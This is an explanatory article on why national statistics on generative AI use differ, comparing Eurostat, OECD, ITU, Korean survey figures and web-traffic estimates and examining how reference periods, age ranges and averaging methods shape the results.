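The usual explanation for differences in use is skills. Digital Watch's *AI is changing how Europeans work and learn* attributes high use to digital literacy and familiarity with technology, and low use to limited awareness and practical skills. Denmark and Romania fit this explanation well. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey that Lucau and colleagues cite, 89% of Danes but only 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use digital technologies in daily life.

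Greece fits this pattern less well. Only 44% of Greeks were online in 2010, a level Austria had almost reached in 2003, yet in 2025 a larger share of Greeks (44.1%) than Austrians (39.4%) used AI. Widespread AI use evidently doesn't require a long history of internet use, although Greeks may have caught up in skills since 2010.

Differences in age and education can't explain the whole gap between Romania and Denmark. Romania's rate would be 41% if everyone there used AI as much as Romanian graduates do, and 44.1% if everyone used it as much as Romanians aged 16 to 24. Both figures are below Denmark's 48.4%.

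Jobs probably matter as well. In Spain, 50.8% of non-manual workers had used AI in 2025, against 24.2% of manual workers, so a country with more office jobs should have a higher rate. Non-manual workers were also more likely to use AI privately (40.4% against 21.0%). They may learn to use it at work and then use it privately, or the kind of person who holds an office job may be more interested in AI anyway.

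Trust seems a weaker explanation. Danes are far more likely than Romanians to trust their parliament (67% against 25%), but in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne they trusted AI less, averaging 3.8 out of 7 against 4.1 in Romania. However, that survey used online panels, and 56% of its Romanian respondents had a degree. It also found more regular or occasional AI users in Romania (62%) than in Denmark (57%), the reverse of Eurostat's ranking. Romanians who don't answer online surveys may well trust AI less.

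Lucau and colleagues conclude that the gap is more consistent with differences in skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education than with differences in trust. This is reasonable, but they compare published totals for only two countries and say that they cannot separate the causes. Their evidence on opportunities is also partly circular, because some of it is how many people already use AI for work and study.

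Some of the gap between countries may just reflect later adoption in some of them. Spain was 10.5 percentage points behind Denmark in 2025, then gained 16.9 points in a year and passed Denmark's 2025 rate. At Spain's pace, Romania would need almost two years to reach that rate.

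## How does the OECD compare countries whose surveys ask different questions?

The OECD compares countries using a database that combines two sets of national results, according to its *ICT Access and Usage by Households*. For most European countries, the OECD uses Eurostat's published figures. It collects figures separately from the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Chile, Brazil, Japan, Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Switzerland. Brazil is the only one of these thirteen countries that is not an OECD member.

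The thirteen countries choose their own survey methods and describe them in separate notes. Their breakdowns, such as those by age, follow Eurostat's categories unless the notes state otherwise. A national office can often match these categories by recalculating its results, for example to cover only people aged 16 to 74. But if it asked people about the past year, it cannot convert their answers into a figure for the last three months.

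The European part of the database covers 25 of the 27 EU countries. It includes Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, which don't belong to the OECD, but not Cyprus or Malta. This is why *As AI use surges across the EU* (Trindade Pereira and Dumitru, 2026) lists Greeks, Danes and Estonians among the top users but not the Maltese, whose rate of 46.5% was higher than Greece's.

### An average of what?

In 2025, 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI tools, according to ITIF (2026), a US think tank that took the figure from the database in February 2026. The OECD (2026) had published the main results in January, with the gaps between groups:

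| Gap in use | OECD, 2025 |
|---|---|
| By age | 53.6 percentage points |
| By education | About 21 points |
| By income | About 21 points |
| Between men and women | 4.2 points |

Three-quarters of students aged 16 and over used the tools, compared with 41.1% of people in work, 36.7% of the unemployed and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru report that people in the richest households used AI most in 22 of the 25 EU countries, but people in the poorest households used it most in Belgium and Slovakia.

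For the European countries, the answers cover the three months before an interview in spring 2025. Both secondary accounts get this period wrong. ITIF describes use "over the course of the year", and Trindade Pereira and Dumitru describe use in the last three months of 2025.

The OECD's average is 4.1 points above the EU's 32.7%, more likely because of how it is calculated than because people outside Europe use AI more. The EU rate counts every person equally, so Germany affects it far more than Estonia does. The OECD's figure is a simple average of countries, so Germany and Estonia affect it equally, and the many small European countries with high rates raise it.

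Eurostat's rates for Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Spain show how much this matters. All twelve belong to both the EU and the OECD. The weighted averages below use rough total populations:

| Countries | Simple average | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve | 39% | 33% |
| The twelve plus Norway, Switzerland and Turkey | 39% | 29% |

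For the twelve countries, the simple average is about six percentage points higher than the weighted average, a difference larger than the gap between the OECD and EU figures. Turkey lowers the weighted average because it has some 86 million people and a rate of only 17%.

The OECD has 11 other European members, not counting the UK, which has left the EU survey. A simple average of all 26 would equal 36.8% if those 11 averaged about 33%. That rate is plausible because subtracting the countries with known rates from the EU total leaves about 34% for the remaining EU countries, although that figure mostly reflects Germany, France and Poland.

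Weighting by population would instead give about 31% for the 26 countries, and adding Korea at 44.5% would raise this only to 32–33%. To reach 36.8%, the average would also have to include a country as large as the United States with a rate of about 44%. This can't be ruled out, but a simple average of mainly European countries fits the 36.8% figure without that assumption.

The education gap is also larger in the EU as a whole, at almost 27 points, than in the OECD average, at about 21. In a simple average, Estonia's gap of 7 points counts as much as a large country's.

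Trindade Pereira and Dumitru describe the average as covering all 38 OECD countries, but probably not every member had a comparable figure for 2025. In ITU's comparison of national questions, the Canadian entry is a 2022 survey with questions on knowledge of AI and trust in it, but none on use.

Most of the European countries behind the 36.8% figure had no comparable figure for 2024, so it can't show a surge, although the OECD headlined its release "AI use by individuals surges across the OECD".

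The age gaps also need careful comparison. ITIF reports that 14% of the oldest group, people aged 55 to 75, used the tools. If the OECD's gap of about 54 points is between that group and people aged 16 to 24, about 68% of the younger group used them. The EU's gap between people aged 16 to 24 and those aged 65 to 74 is about 57 points, which is wider partly because its oldest group is older.

### A month, a year or ever

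The ITU comparison, from August 2025, shows how far the questions differ outside the EU survey:

| Survey | What it asks about | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Generative AI tools used to create content | Last three months |
| Brazil, 2025 | AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or WhatsApp's Meta AI | Last three months |
| Colombia | Using the internet for AI tools, such as chatbots or tools for video, design or writing | Last 12 months |
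| UK, 2023 | Having "chosen to use" AI in day-to-day life, and using AI chatbots | Past month |
| Korea, 2023 | Areas in which people know or have experience of services based on AI | None stated |

The period a question covers can by itself change the result a lot. In a hypothetical country, 25% of people have used a chatbot in the past month, 33% in the past three months, 40% in the past year and 45% at some point. A question about the past month, like Britain's, would give 25%, and one about the past year, like Colombia's, would give 40%, even though people's chatbot use is the same.

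Brazil's question is the closest to Eurostat's. It covers the same three-month period but doesn't limit use to creating content. It also names the assistant in WhatsApp, a messaging app many people already use, which should help them remember using the assistant. Someone who asked that assistant for a bus timetable could easily answer yes in Brazil and no in Europe.

The UK question comes from an opinion survey rather than a household ICT survey. Its first part refers explicitly to what people have chosen to do, whereas Eurostat only implies that the use is conscious. Its three possible answers (a lot, a little, not at all) also give a rough idea of how much people use AI.

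Surveys also differ in the ages they cover. Brazil's includes people aged 10 and over, according to *Sample design for a national household survey* (2026). NIC.br, which runs the survey, has redesigned the sample for the 2026 round to take account of the latest census, so part of any change between Brazil's 2025 and 2026 figures could come from the new sample.

### Korea's 44.5%

Korea's science ministry found that 44.5% of people had used generative AI in 2025, up from 33.3% in 2024, according to Digital Today. The survey covered 50,750 people in 22,671 households, so chance error is small. Korea's figure is almost 12 percentage points higher than the EU's 32.7%, but the two are not directly comparable, for at least two important reasons.

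First, the Korean survey includes everyone aged three and over. Small children and people over 74 rarely use these tools, so including them lowers the rate. Suppose that people aged 16 to 74 make up 80% of those covered, and that 10% of everyone else has used generative AI. The rate for people aged 16 to 74 would then be:

(44.5 − 0.20 × 10) ÷ 0.80 = 53.1%

Second, the Korean figure seems to count anyone who has ever used generative AI, which raises it. If one in ten of these people had not used it in the last three months, the 53.1% would fall to about 48%. If three in ten had not, it would fall to 37%. The two differences would cancel out if about one in six had not used it in that period.

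Under these assumptions, Korea is ahead of the EU average, but its lead could be 5 or 15 points. The OECD can remove the first difference by asking Korea for results for ages 16 to 74, but removing the second would require a new survey question.

The 11.2-point increase is also hard to compare with growth in Europe. The Korean figure counts everyone who has ever used a chatbot, including people who tried one once and gave up, so it can hardly fall. Under the EU definition, those people drop out of the count after three months. The 2025 Korean survey also added questions about specific services and paid subscriptions. If interviewers named those services before asking about use in general, the names could have reminded some people of a tool they had tried.

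In the same survey, the share of people who reported experience with AI varied widely with what counted as AI. When asked about AI services in areas such as housing, transport and education, 67.0% of people said they had experience of them. That is 22.5 percentage points more than for generative AI among the same respondents in the same year.

Differences in the lists of example tools probably matter less in Korea, because nearly every questionnaire names ChatGPT, by far the most used tool there. ChatGPT users made up 41.8%, compared with 9.8% for Gemini, 2.2% for Copilot and 2.0% for the Korean service Clova X. If these are shares of everyone surveyed, about 94% of Korean generative AI users had used ChatGPT.

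### Slow work on a common question

The OECD's model survey is the obvious place to fix these problems, because national offices outside Europe already draw on it. But the database is based on the 2015 version, which was written before the public had access to generative AI tools. The OECD reviewed official questions on AI in *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021), but that paper dealt with firms.

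Work on AI questions for individuals picked up in 2025. Benoit (2025) reports in *OECD work on measuring e-commerce and the digital economy* that the OECD's working party on digital measurement held a roundtable in April 2025 on how to define AI and measure its use by businesses and individuals. The working party then discussed an annotated outline for a handbook on measuring AI. The outline covers a definition for statistical surveys, questions for households and businesses, and spending on AI. A workshop on definitions was due in April 2026.

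In December 2025 the OECD was still working out what an updated model survey should contain. Benoit mentions a module on AI and new indicators on AI literacy. The OECD also plans to collect data directly from EU countries, but only for new questions in its model survey that Eurostat doesn't already cover. That could fill gaps in the EU survey, such as how often people use AI. But taking part would be voluntary, and national offices already struggle to keep their questionnaires short.

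Neither the handbook nor a revised model survey appears to have come out by early December 2026. The OECD (2026) has published a *Going Digital Measurement Roadmap*, with ten actions to coordinate digital statistics. Its introduction lists improving international comparability among the key challenges (reproduced in The Living Library's *The OECD Going Digital Measurement Roadmap 2026*). The roadmap's reference list still includes the 2015 model survey.

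### The ITU's five priorities

The ITU brings in countries far beyond the OECD. Its expert group on household statistics set up a subgroup on AI, which met online five times between March and July 2025. The ITU subgroup recommended that countries develop indicators on five subjects:

- whether people use AI;
- whether they are aware of it;
- how often they use it;
- the area of life they use it in, such as education or work;
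- the specific activities they use it for, such as generating an image.

Members of the subgroup disagreed about whether to ask about activities or areas of life. People recognise an activity such as translating a text more easily than a broad area such as "work", but activities change with the technology, so the list would need frequent updates. Areas of life are more stable and match the responsibilities of ministries, but people may not connect a tool with an area unless the question gives examples. The subgroup wanted more tests before choosing. For the first survey rounds, it suggested adding an open question about other uses and said the answers could later become fixed categories.

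The subgroup also proposed a common definition of AI as technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity". It intended the definition for people who write questionnaires and train interviewers, and advised against using such technical language with respondents.

These recommendations would lead surveys to ask about more similar things, but they do not set a common reference period or age range. Korea could follow all of them and still publish a figure that includes three-year-olds and counts use at any time in the past. Agreeing on a three-month reference period and an age range of 16 to 74 would probably make countries' figures more comparable than agreeing on a definition of AI would.

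According to the ITU (2025) summary of the meeting, the full expert group accepted the recommendations in September 2025, though members worried about lengthening already long questionnaires. The group asked the subgroup to propose sets of questions for further study and to assess whether AI could join the ITU's core indicators. The subgroup's leader submitted a second report, Paredes's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), in August 2026, before the expert groups' September meeting in Geneva.

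### Counting visitors instead of asking people

A team at OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, has tried to measure use without questionnaires. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates from Similarweb, a company that tracks website traffic, partly through a panel of millions of internet users. The team divides the number of people who visit the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a month by the population, counting each person once even if they visit more than one.

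Across 37 member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, the average rate of use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest rate, which rose from 36% to 63%, and use more than doubled in Japan and Turkey. The average doesn't describe the OECD, because this intergovernmental group includes countries outside it, such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

For the last quarter of 2025, the web measure gives 27%, compared with just under 33% in the EU survey. The OECD.AI team mainly puts the difference down to what each source counts:

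| | EU household survey | Web-traffic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a user | Anyone who used a generative AI tool at least once in three months | Visitors to three chatbot websites, averaged over the months |
| Phone apps | Included | Left out |
| AI inside other products | Included if people recognise it | Left out |
| Percentage of whom | People aged 16 to 74 | The whole population |

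Someone who opens ChatGPT once, in November, counts as a full user in a survey covering October to December. The web measure counts them in only one of the three months, so they add a third of a user to the quarterly average. It doesn't count people who use ChatGPT only through the phone app, even if they use it every day.

The last row of the table could account for the whole difference, though the team doesn't include it among its explanations. The EU survey represents about 332 million people aged 16 to 74, out of a total population of about 450 million. If nobody outside that age range used the tools, the EU's 32.7% would be about 24% of the whole population, below the web measure's 27%. The web figure is also more than half a year newer and covers different countries, so there's no reason to expect the two to match.

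The team reports a correlation of 0.63 between its estimates and the Eurostat figures, which is a moderate match, though it calls its estimates "strongly aligned" with other sources. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.4, so one measure accounts for roughly 40% of the variation between countries in the other. The correlation with Microsoft's estimates, which draw on the company's own usage data, is higher at 0.78.

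The breakdown by sex gives more reason to doubt the web data. In those data, women in Finland and Ireland use chatbots at a higher rate than men, but in the official surveys men are ahead by roughly 10 percentage points in both countries. If men there are more likely than women to use apps or other tools, that could explain part of the discrepancy. The surveys sample people at random and ask about all generative AI tools, so they are the better guide to who uses AI.

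Web traffic is more useful for following change between surveys because it is available every month and doesn't require agreeing on a question two years ahead. The share of visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38% to 48% between February 2024 and February 2026, which fits the rapid growth among older people in the Norwegian and Latvian surveys. However, if people move from websites to apps, the measured rate would fall even if they used chatbots as much as before.
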